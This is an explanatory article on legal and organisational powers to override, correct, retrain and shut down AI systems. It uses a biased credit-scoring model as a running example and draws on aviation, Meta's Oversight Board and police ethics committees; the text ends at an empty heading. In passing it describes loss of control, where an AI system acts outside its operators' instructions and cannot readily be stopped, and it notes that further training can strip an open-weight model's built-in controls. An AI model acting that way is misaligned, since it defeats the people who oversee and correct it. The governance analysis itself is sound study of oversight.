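# Enforceable powers to shut down, correct and retrain AI systems

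## Advice, override and compulsion in human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and act when it goes wrong. An overseer may be an operator at a screen, a safety committee inside a company, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court. Overseers differ in what they can do about a problem they find. Some have only an advisory role, meaning that the company or agency they address may lawfully ignore their findings. Others hold intervention rights, which are recognised entitlements to change what a system does, or to make the organisation that built or uses it do so.

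### A credit model and six possible responses

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and lets it approve or reject loan applications. After six months, a bank analyst finds that the model is far more likely to reject people who took time off work to raise children than other applicants with the same repayment record. Nobody intended this; the model learned the pattern from old loan files.

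The software company is the developer, the firm that builds and supplies the model (EU law says "provider"). The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The model is essentially a large file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Running the trained model on a new application to get a score is called inference. Retraining means training the model further, or again from scratch, to change its behaviour or remove something it learned. The company can stop the scoring itself if the bank sends each application to the company's servers, but if the bank holds its own copy of the weights, the bank has to stop it.

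An overseer who learns of the analyst's finding might do any of the following, depending on who the overseer is:

1. Advise. An outside evaluator sends the bank the figures and recommends a fix. The bank may read the letter and do nothing.
2. Demand a reasoned reply. The bank still decides, but it must explain its decision in writing by a set date.
3. Override one output. A loan officer sets aside the rejection of one applicant and approves the loan. The model keeps running and scores the next applicant as before.
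4. Veto a release. A safety committee at the software company refuses to let the next version go out to banks until the gap closes. The version already in use stays in use.
5. Order a correction. A regulator orders the company to retrain the model, add a safeguard, or delete the data or the model itself.
6. Order a shutdown. A regulator or court orders the bank to stop running the model, either altogether or only for some loans or customers.

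Correction orders and shutdown orders are binding, which means the addressee has a legal duty to obey and faces a sanction if it does not. The committee's veto is usually based on the company's own rules rather than on law.

Advice, override and compulsion are ordered by how much of someone else's decision the overseer takes over, not by cost. Halting one loan product for a day may cost a bank less than months of retraining. An instruction to shut a system down is too vague to act on unless the overseer states which users and functions it covers.

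Some day-to-day oversight goes further than overriding one output but stops short of ordering a correction. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) says that users of a decision-making system can intervene by rejecting a decision, modifying it, changing the data, thresholds or rules for the case at hand, or changing them for certain types of future case. In his example, an AI system at an industrial plant warns that a pump is about to fail. The operator can ignore the warning, or raise the pressure threshold and then check whether past warnings that proved correct would still have appeared. At the bank, the equivalent would be to spend a month using a lower cut-off score for applicants with a career break, while someone compares the results. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes after which the automation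 resumes, which excludes both the emergency stop and lasting reconfiguration. If users have to step in repeatedly, he argues, it is better to replace or reconfigure the system.

The credit model is a case of that kind, because an override helps one applicant but doesn't correct a pattern across thousands. A loan officer who handles a few dozen files a week would probably never see the gap that the analyst found. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes the conclusions of a working group on job-matching platforms. The group also distinguished risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination, and concluded that oversight has to work at both levels.

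Different overseers need different ways to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers and illustrates them from medicine. In real time, a radiologist corrects an error in one AI-generated report. At the systemic layer, a designer watches for drift in the model over many tasks and eventually retrains it. At the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to mandate retraining. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps the flows of information and commands in an oversight system, as a computer-security analyst would. In this map, oversight staff receive instructions from their superiors and send the AI system shutdown commands and corrections to its parameters. The external advisory board sends only guidelines to the oversight staff and has no direct link to the AI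 system.

### What kind of right an intervention right is

The word "right" covers several legal relations, and an intervention right is not the most familiar of them. The American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, distinguished these relations and paired each with its counterpart for the other party. A claim is a right in the strict sense, and its counterpart is a duty. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off. A power is the legal ability to change someone's legal position by a voluntary act. Its counterpart is a liability, which here means exposure to such a change, not an obligation to pay damages.

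Hohfeld's example of a liability is jury service. A Virginia statute made free white men between twenty-one and sixty "liable to serve as jurors", but the statute alone gave none of them a duty to serve. A man had that duty only once the litigants and court officers took the steps needed to impose it on him. A bank whose regulator has shutdown powers is in much the same position. It has no duty to switch off its credit model until the regulator orders it to. The order creates that duty and gives the regulator a claim that the bank comply.

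A right to intervene that can compel is therefore a power first, and it yields a claim when the overseer uses it. If the law gives applicants only a claim against unfair rejection, a bank that rejects them unfairly is already breaking a duty, but someone has to prove the breach before the bank has to change anything. If a regulator has a power to intervene, its decision creates the bank's duty to stop, and any dispute is then about whether that decision was lawful.

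Most of the six responses fit this scheme without strain:

- An adviser has what Hohfeld calls a privilege, which is simply the absence of a duty to keep quiet. She has no power over the bank, and the bank has an immunity against her.
- An overseer who can demand a reasoned reply has a small power. It creates a duty to answer and leaves the decision where it was. Hohfeld's innkeeper is similar: a traveller who applies properly and offers payment thereby puts the innkeeper under a duty to take him in.
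- A loan officer who overrides a rejection uses the power of an agent. The bank has given her the ability to bind it to a loan, and it can usually take that ability away again.

A safety committee's veto over model releases can take two forms. Staff may be free to release a model unless the committee forbids it, or they may need the committee's consent first. If the committee is slow, understaffed or absent, the model can be released under the first rule but not under the second.

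Someone who holds a power can also be subject to another person's power. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, a ship's captain has the power to order a midshipman to scrub the deck, and an admiral has the power to relieve the captain of command. A company's board may have similar authority over its safety committee, and a court may have the power to annul a regulator's order or suspend it during an appeal (a stay). An overseer's power is therefore only as secure as the overseer's own protection from the people above. The encyclopedia's example of such protection, or immunity, is a civil servant whom a new government may not dismiss.

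Hohfeld distinguishes the legal power to do something from the privilege of doing it. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, but he lacks, as regards Y, the privilege of doing so. Similarly, an official may have the power to order a bank to shut down an AI system and yet be wrong to use it, for instance to favour the bank's competitor. The order could still bind the bank until a court sets it aside.

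Philosophers disagree about whether a bare power counts as a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some stipulate that every right is or includes a claim, but that definition excludes the US Congress's sole right to declare war. The "will theory" holds that a right gives its holder control over another's duty, which describes a shutdown power well. The rival "interest theory" ties rights to the holder's own interests. It fits a shutdown power less easily, because a regulator holds its powers to protect borrowers' interests rather than its own.

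### Authority and ability

Hohfeld distinguished legal power from mental or physical power. With AI systems, a regulator can easily use its legal power to sign an order, but there may be no one able to carry it out.

| | The change is technically possible | The change is technically out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | A regulator orders the bank to stop using the credit model, and the bank removes it from its loan system | A regulator orders a developer to recall weights that it has already published |
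| **No public authority** | A cloud host can cut off a customer whose model runs on its machines | A researcher finds the bias from outside and can only publish the finding |

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are the clearest case of legal authority over a model without the ability to control it, because others can run copies outside the developer's control. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight of it when others deploy it, and that further training can bypass the developer's built-in controls. A recall order would still legally bind the developer, but the developer could not carry it out.

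The cloud host's contract may give it some authority to suspend the customer. But no legislature gave it the job of judging credit models, nobody can appeal to it under public law, and it may prefer to keep a paying customer.

A legislature can combine the legal authority to control an AI system with the technical ability to do so in two ways. It can direct its orders at whoever has the technical means, such as the system's host, or it can require that systems have those means built in. The EU AI Act takes the second approach for high-risk systems, requiring that the people overseeing them can intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output.

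### What a power to intervene leaves out

The bank's risk committee may fail to act even if it has the authority to switch off the credit model and the switch works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. From the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, they derive four conditions and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four.

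Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, and what counts as sufficient depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the developer. Observing alone does not count, and neither do "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking an action that others in the workplace disregard by default. An unattractive option does count, so someone who could halt a whole production line has causal power even if halting it would be foolish.

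An overseer has epistemic access if they know enough about the decision situation to recognise that a risk exists, which actions would reduce it and what else those actions would do. Their knowledge need not be perfect. The bank's committee lacks epistemic access if its monthly report gives the overall approval rate but doesn't break it down by career history.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Sleep deprivation can undermine it, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Ditz and colleagues also include threats from another person, because that person is then directing the overseer's actions.

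An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who oversees an admissions system and overwrites the outputs that rank people of colour highly. His causal power lets him act on his prejudice. Ordinary conflicts of role can also do damage. For example, a committee member whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason not to look closely at a model that brings in business.

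An intervention right supplies only causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. In their overview of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues link intervention options to causal power alone and training to all four conditions, though these links are based on judgement, not measurements. A right on paper may not supply even causal power. The order to recall published weights, for example, looks very much like a pseudo-option.

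The definition of causal power does not require legal compulsion. If a bank reliably acts on its evaluator's letters, the evaluator has a causal connection to the outcome, though the bank can end it whenever it likes. The definition cannot settle whether that is good enough, because the answer depends on the bank's habits and incentives.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an overseer who had no real means to prevent a harm was not responsible for preventing it, whatever her job title. Gaube and colleagues warn that when an organisation gives people responsibility without agency, it creates an illusion of human control.

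Some experimental evidence supports treating the conditions as connected in practice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash when they had no meaningful choice. These findings concern perceptions and do not show that participants actually knew less, or that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

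Overseers' motivation has had less attention than their authority. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for clarity about their role, insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Of these requests, only the wish to contribute resembles a demand for more authority. The workshop had only twelve participants, so it cannot establish much about oversight at banks or regulators.

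All four conditions describe individuals. Sterz and colleagues left out group responsibility for simplicity, though they think their account could include it. For a regulator, something like self-control would presumably include having enough staff and independence to carry out its decisions, and fitting intentions would include freedom from capture by the industry it regulates.

### Oversight and control

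Researchers disagree about whether a person who can only watch and report is performing oversight. Manheim and Homewood say that they are. They define control as operational action before or during a system's use that aims to prevent failures, and oversight as either review after the event or a function of policy and governance. Oversight is meant to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid the next one. Audits, incident reports and appeals to a human reviewer all count, as does red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults. But they add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control. For example, if an audit finds bias in the bank's model before launch, somebody must still change the model or hold it back to protect people.

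Gaube and colleagues instead define oversight as requiring one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Intervention can range from correcting an output to retraining or redesigning the system. Langer and colleagues also define oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs. Herrmann calls review and intervention inseparable.

When the loan officer reads a rejected file, both camps would say she is overseeing. When she reverses the rejection, Gaube and colleagues would say she is still overseeing, while Manheim and Homewood would say her oversight has triggered an act of control. They accept that the boundary depends partly on how the system is described. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as an automated process plus an overseer, or as one larger system that includes a human control. But they still insist that managers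 state which risk each method addresses and how it could fail.

The wording matters most in statutes and contracts. If "oversight" includes review after the event, a company could satisfy a duty of oversight with an annual audit, even if it had no means of stopping the system. Manheim and Homewood warn that such passive methods may fulfil a governance responsibility but still be insufficient to prevent loss of control, where a system acts outside its developer's or operator's instructions and they cannot readily stop it. Gaube and colleagues' definition rules out treating an audit alone as oversight, but it also excludes the work of auditors and advisory boards whose reports may do a great deal of good.

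In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein doubts that a single definition of human oversight is enough. He argues that the law calls for a human in three different capacities, as final decision-maker, as system operator, and as an input to a supply chain. Each capacity involves a different relation to the organisation that controls the automation and has different consequences for who is responsible when things go wrong. A bank's compliance file may list both a loan officer who formally makes every lending decision and a technician who watches the scoring system for faults as "human oversight", though only the loan officer can grant or refuse a loan.

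## Whether advisory oversight is enough

A software company that receives an outside evaluator's letter about its credit model may correct the model or ignore the letter. Defenders of advisory oversight expect that the company will usually correct the model, and think that a power to compel corrections would make the company more guarded without making the model fairer. Critics expect it to make the cheap corrections and put off the expensive ones. Both views rest on claims about how organisations behave, and much of the evidence comes from aviation, social media and policing, where advisory bodies have left some record of what happened to their advice.

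### The case for advice

Developers know more about their systems than overseers do. They hold the training data and test results, and they employ the engineers who can say what a change would break. An overseer may therefore order the wrong remedy. For example, a regulator might make a developer delete career breaks from the training data, but the model could still identify the same people by gaps in their pension contributions.

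West Midlands Police, in England, has a data ethics committee of academics, lay members and police representatives that advises on its AI projects. One project is a model that predicts which known offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes. In a check covering September 2021 to April 2022, 38% of its high-harm predictions were correct, a lower share than in initial testing. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) found no comment on the drop in the committee's minutes.

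But a developer may know about a fault and leave it in place. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft with four bolts missing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them, traced the accident to Boeing's process for removing parts. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, problems with that process were repetitive and systemic, and Boeing's corrective actions had not fixed them. A developer's greater knowledge is a good reason to let it choose how to fix a fault, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to fix it. A regulator can order the company to close the gap in rejection rates by March and leave the method to its engineers.

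Another premise is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. Aviation offers some support for this. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and removing the names. Pilots and other aviation workers have since filed well over a million reports. However, part of the incentive to report comes from the FAA's power to punish, because a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid the FAA's penalty for it.

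Federal law also helps the NTSB separate learning from punishment by keeping its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The agency can get firms to make changes before it formally recommends any. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track near Philadelphia in May 2025, the operator worked with NTSB investigators, cut approach speeds at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 miles per hour and installed devices that trigger emergency braking. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" that year. But it can subpoena documents and witnesses, so the firms' candour is not wholly voluntary. An AI evaluator without that power sees what the developer chooses to show. A developer also has more to lose than a pilot who reports one bad landing, because admitting a fault may mean withdrawing a product.

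Defenders of advisory oversight add that reputation and liability already push developers to act. A company caught selling a biased credit model could lose customers and face discrimination claims, and an evaluator's unanswered warning would help the claimants. Many developers publish safety pledges partly to protect their reputations. This pressure works best when people can see the harm and trace it to the company. A rejected loan applicant sees only one rejection, and would have no way of knowing that other parents with the same repayment record had fared as badly. Liability is also a form of compulsion, since a court can order the company to pay, but it applies only after the harm has happened.

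Japan's national AI policy relies partly on companies' concern for their reputation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's 2025 AI Promotion Act as using guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties on companies. The framework scores what policies provide on paper, so it cannot show whether Japanese developers respond to these measures.

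The last premise is that binding powers produce delay, litigation and minimal compliance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, made this argument about a US bill that would let the government order AI systems shut down. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warned that companies would do only what the government's standard required, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His prediction could hold for developers that would have exceeded a legal minimum, but the minimum would still raise the standard of any that would have done nothing.

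Delay in enforcement is easier to document. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024, partly over how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. It reached preliminary findings 18 months later, in October 2025, and subsequently accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding, with four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool, and Meta agreed to cut this to two.

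Advice can be just as slow. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the agency usually takes several years to close a recommendation. Binding orders can also be very fast. The day after the Boeing panel blew out, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of the same type until operators had inspected them. The NTSB published its findings and 19 new recommendations in June 2025, more than seventeen months after the accident. The two timelines aren't directly comparable, because the NTSB had to explain the danger and the FAA needed only to suspect one before acting.

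### The case for compulsion

The case for compulsion starts from the premise that correction is expensive. Retraining a model takes staff and computing power, and withdrawing it in the meantime loses sales. Where correction is cheap, advice may be enough. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the NTSB asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, to improve its maintenance instructions and warn operators about an unapproved part. The company revised its manual and sent the warning, as most companies would after ten deaths, and the NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026.

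A cautious developer may lose business to its rivals. If one company withdraws its credit model for six months, banks will buy from another. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, so a company may sincerely favour a rule it would not follow alone. An order against one company leaves the disadvantage in place, and may help competitors whose models have the same fault but have not yet been investigated. Thierer makes a related point about foreign rivals, since American law does not govern Chinese systems.

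The people a model harms are often not the developer's customers. The software company sells to banks, but the people it harms are the banks' applicants, who did not choose the model and cannot cancel the contract. People whom a police model wrongly flags are in the same position. When the harm falls on users themselves, as when a translation tool makes mistakes, the developer has more reason to listen because unhappy users can leave.

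Finally, a developer can ignore advice when it matters most. Advisory oversight is tested when advice conflicts with the company's plans, for example by opposing a product that the chief executive has promised in public. But the rejected advice may be wrong. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial work" in its regulations, so that operators could not exploit a loophole. The FAA answered that its existing guidance was safer because it let inspectors consider a wide variety of activities. In 2025 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action", but this was the NTSB's own judgment, not an independent ruling.

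### The compliance condition

The two cases meet in a simple inequality. A developer that weighs only its own costs follows advice when

c ≤ r + pF

Here c is the cost of correction, and r is the loss the developer expects if it ignores the advice, including lost customers, legal claims and staff who leave. p is the chance of a sanction, and F is its size. If oversight is only advisory, F is zero, so the developer acts only if c ≤ r.

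Suppose the evaluator finds that the credit model needs a modest round of retraining, which would cost the software company €2 million. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the finding becomes widely known, in which case it would lose €10 million in contracts and claims. Its expected loss, r, is therefore €3 million. This is more than the cost of retraining, so the company retrains the model without being ordered to.

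Now suppose the company must also withdraw the model from sale for six months to collect new data. The lost sales raise the cost of correction, c, to €12 million. The risk to the company's reputation has not changed, so it ignores the letter. If the uncorrected model would then do €40 million of harm to applicants, society forgoes a correction worth more than three times its cost.

| Case (invented figures, € million) | c | r | p | F | r + pF | Result |
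|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small correction, advice only | 2 | 3 | – | 0 | 3 | Company corrects |
| Large correction, advice only | 12 | 3 | – | 0 | 3 | Company ignores the advice |
| Large correction, with a fine | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 30 | 12 | Company corrects, just |
| The same fine, but the company shares less | 12 | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 6 | Company ignores the advice |

The argument about candour applies to the last row. If the threat of a fine makes the company hide its test results, the regulator detects fewer faults and p falls. Raising F to compensate may lower p further. A duty to disclose, or protection for employees who report problems, would help keep p from falling.

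Compulsion can also force a correction that nobody should want. If the evaluator has misread the data and the true harm is €5 million, the fine in the third row makes the company spend €12 million to prevent it. If the oversight were only advisory, the company, which perhaps understood the data better, would have refused. The condition predicts only whether a developer obeys, not whether the overseer is right.

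An adviser can affect a company's reputation by publishing a report that names it, whereas a private letter has no such effect unless somebody leaks it. A right to publish may therefore be the easiest way to improve advisory oversight. It has little effect on a company that few people have heard of or whose customers don't care.

Managers rarely know the p in this inequality, and may underestimate it if they have never dealt with the regulator. F cannot usefully exceed what the company can pay, so fines may be too small to deter a small developer whose model could do enormous harm. The inequality also assumes that the developer has a choice. If a regulator can order a cloud host to stop running the model for every customer, the developer's calculation matters much less.

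### Adoption rates

The NTSB is the usual example of advice that works. Recipients have carried out the recommended action for 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. The rate has changed little for decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. In 2025 the agency closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, or about 90% acceptable. Its website gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%.

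The rate is lower for the FAA, which had 9 acceptable closures and 6 unacceptable ones in 2025. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA were still open at the end of the year with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable. The highway safety regulator had no unacceptable closures, but 62 of its open recommendations had unacceptable responses. An agency can avoid unacceptable closures for years by neither complying nor formally refusing. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, a joint investigation with InvestigateTV, found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or in a new recommendation after another crash.

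The FAA's own directives are binding. Once it issues an airworthiness directive, nobody may lawfully fly an affected aircraft except in accordance with it. It is tempting to compare the 82% with the near-total compliance one would expect of such directives, but they are different kinds of request:

- The FAA normally considers costs and objections before it issues a directive, so the most contested ideas may never become one. NTSB's *Status Definitions* stated in 2008 that the Board did not conduct formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations.
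- The NTSB decides for itself whether a response is acceptable, and 82% covers only closed files. It may close a file because a company has gone out of business or because a newer recommendation has replaced the old one.
- Investigators who expect a refusal may ask for less. A rate of adoption cannot count the advice that they never gave.

Many NTSB recommendations also ask a regulator to use its binding powers. When the FAA agrees and issues a directive, the NTSB's record improves, but airlines change their aircraft because they are legally required to. The 82% figure therefore partly measures how well advice works on regulators who can compel others to act. The government's transport agencies also can't ignore the recommendations, because federal law requires them to respond within 90 days.

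The response to the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows that advisory recommendations can be acted on at once or left open. That March, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes near the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more at the end of its investigation in early 2026. Six months later, its chair complained that the country was no closer to addressing many of the gaps that had contributed to the accident (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Congress was then considering legislation that would make some of the recommendations binding. The NTSB noted that one provision, on collision-avoidance equipment for helicopters, would not apply to military aircraft, although the helicopter in the collision belonged to the US Army.

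Meta's Oversight Board publishes a similar count. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, and Meta has undertaken to obey its rulings. That undertaking binds Meta through its own rules, with no public sanction behind it. The Board also recommends changes to policy, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may decline. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74% as the share of its 317 recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or described as existing practice. The accompanying table, dated August 2025, adds up to 315:

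| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

Meta has followed between a fifth and three quarters of the Board's advice, depending on what counts as following it. In these figures, a request for clearer wording counts as much as a request to change a policy for billions of users.

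Meta's compliance with the Oversight Board's binding orders is weak evidence of what it would do if the Board's policy recommendations were binding too, because Meta agreed to be bound where complying generally requires little sacrifice. In 2023 the Board ruled on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. The order was binding and the recommendation was not, but deleting one video is also a much smaller step than suspending a head of government, so the case doesn't show whether binding force made the difference.

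Appeals allow a more direct comparison of advice and law. On the Board's recommendation, Meta let users explain the context when they appealed against the removal of a post as hate speech. In October 2025 the European Commission still provisionally found that users could not explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta's binding commitments now include a text box and up to three attached files. These commitments apply to users in the EU and are broader than the Board's change, which covered one category of appeal. However, the Commission acted after the Board and may have asked for something that Meta already knew how to build.

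### Advice against a determined management

How often a company follows its adviser on average is weak evidence of whether it will do so when management is determined to act. In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The new rules were already in force by April, when the Oversight Board responded with 17 recommendations about the overhaul, as reported in The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

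Meta did ask the Board for advice that November, on extending to other countries the system of user-written notes that had replaced fact-checking at home. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board replied in March 2026 with criteria for leaving out or delaying countries, such as those with repressive governments or armed conflict, but did not tell Meta to stop. Meta had already made its decision when it sought advice on how far to extend it. The Board also depends on Meta for money. In May 2026 the Board announced that Meta had extended its funding through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026).

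Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of academics, civil-liberties advocates and former police officials. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

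Their vote did not stop the announcement, but the resignations and public outcry seem to have achieved what the vote could not. In terms of the condition, the members raised r, but they could do so only once, and those who left gave up their advisory role. A company can also stop following advice it once accepted. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

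Axon's ethics board is well known because it broke up in public, while an adviser who talks a company out of a bad idea early gets no press coverage. This one failure therefore does not show how often such boards succeed. Companies that set up ethics boards may also be unusually willing to listen, or unusually keen to appear willing.

West Midlands Police was more receptive to its advisory committee. The committee has no budget or powers, and the chief constable or the elected police commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead. Yet Oswald and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people, heard of several projects that had changed or stopped after its advice. One national project aimed to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers claimed 54% accuracy, which the committee repeatedly told them was too low. The developers then found a coding error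 that made the true figure much lower, and shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections. The force also changed the model for predicting serious offending, removing records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing.

One police interviewee thought the committee had become too powerful, and complained that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for permission that the committee had no authority to give. Another described warning colleagues that a proposal would not survive a meeting with the committee. A respected advisory body can therefore gain something close to a veto, and can influence projects it never sees.

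One member of the West Midlands ethics committee said that the police data team sometimes revised projects without addressing the problem the committee had raised. The force's model originally left out suspects who had never been charged. In 2022 its analysts proposed including them, and the committee was still questioning the proposal in June 2024. In March 2024 the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024).

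There are reasons to discount the positive findings from the West Midlands. Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee, and most of the people her team interviewed had worked with it. No public document systematically records whether the force followed each piece of advice. The force also volunteered for this scrutiny when no other British force had a specialist committee of this kind, so a force that was required to have one may be less willing to listen.

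### The enforcement pyramid

The American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should use both persuasion and punishment. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. The regulator does most of its work at the wide base, by persuading companies. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the narrow top, it suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once the company cooperates.

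On this view, persuasion works better because both sides know that tougher measures can follow. Even when a regulator visits the software company only to make a suggestion, a possible penalty backs that suggestion. If the company expects a 30% chance that refusal ends in a €30 million fine, pF is already €9 million during the visit. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that regulators can take a gentler approach when companies believe they can impose severe penalties.

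The intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a company down is unlikely to use it over a late report, and the company knows this, so p is close to zero for everything short of disaster. Smaller sanctions are more credible. Starting with persuasion also avoids antagonising companies that would have cooperated anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite drew here on the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game. Each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other, the company by evading and the regulator by punishing every slip, but both do better over time if they cooperate. The regulator's best strategy is to cooperate until the company cheats, punish it, and then forgive.

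Meta disputed the European Commission's preliminary findings, then offered changes, and the Commission closed those parts of the case without finding a breach. According to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, Meta could face a sanction if it misses a four-month deadline. In American aviation, the NTSB persuades and a separate agency, the FAA, can ground aircraft.

Critics have found several weaknesses in this approach. It depends on repeated dealings, and a regulator may deal with a small AI developer only once. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, argued in 2008 that companies often respond to competitors, markets or their own internal culture more than to the regulator, so a tougher measure may have no effect. They also doubted that a regulator should start with the mildest measure when the danger is catastrophic. A warning letter would be the wrong first response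 to a model that is helping someone attack a power grid. Braithwaite has answered in later work that starting with persuasion is a presumption, which a regulator can set aside in an emergency.

The threat of the most severe sanction may also be less credible than it looks. A government will hesitate to revoke the licence of a company on which hospitals and banks depend, and a company that knows this can take every lesser sanction less seriously. Christine Parker, who studied Australia's competition regulator, described a related trap in 2006. When businesses and politicians do not regard the offence as morally serious, they see severe penalties as unfair, and the regulator loses the political support it needs to impose them. People have not yet settled how serious many harms from AI are.

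Lawyers object that the enforcement pyramid treats like cases differently. If two companies have the same biased model, one may get a friendly visit and the other a fine because the first was more cooperative. Friendly visits also risk capture, in which the regulator comes to share the company's view and never escalates to penalties. To counter this risk, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to bring cases themselves.

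The Boeing accident is a good argument for having an outsider of this kind. The FAA could use fines, directives and certificates, but the NTSB found that the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning contributed to the accident by failing to ensure that Boeing fixed repeated problems with its removal of parts. The NTSB could only respond to this finding by sending the FAA recommendations.

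## Override and stop powers where the system is used

A regulator usually hears about a faulty AI system after it has affected many people, but a loan officer who opens an application the system has rejected can act before the applicant gets a letter. The EU AI Act requires that people in her position be able to override and stop "high-risk" systems, which include those used in credit scoring, recruitment, education and the courts. However, the Act does little to protect their jobs if they do so.

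### What the AI Act requires

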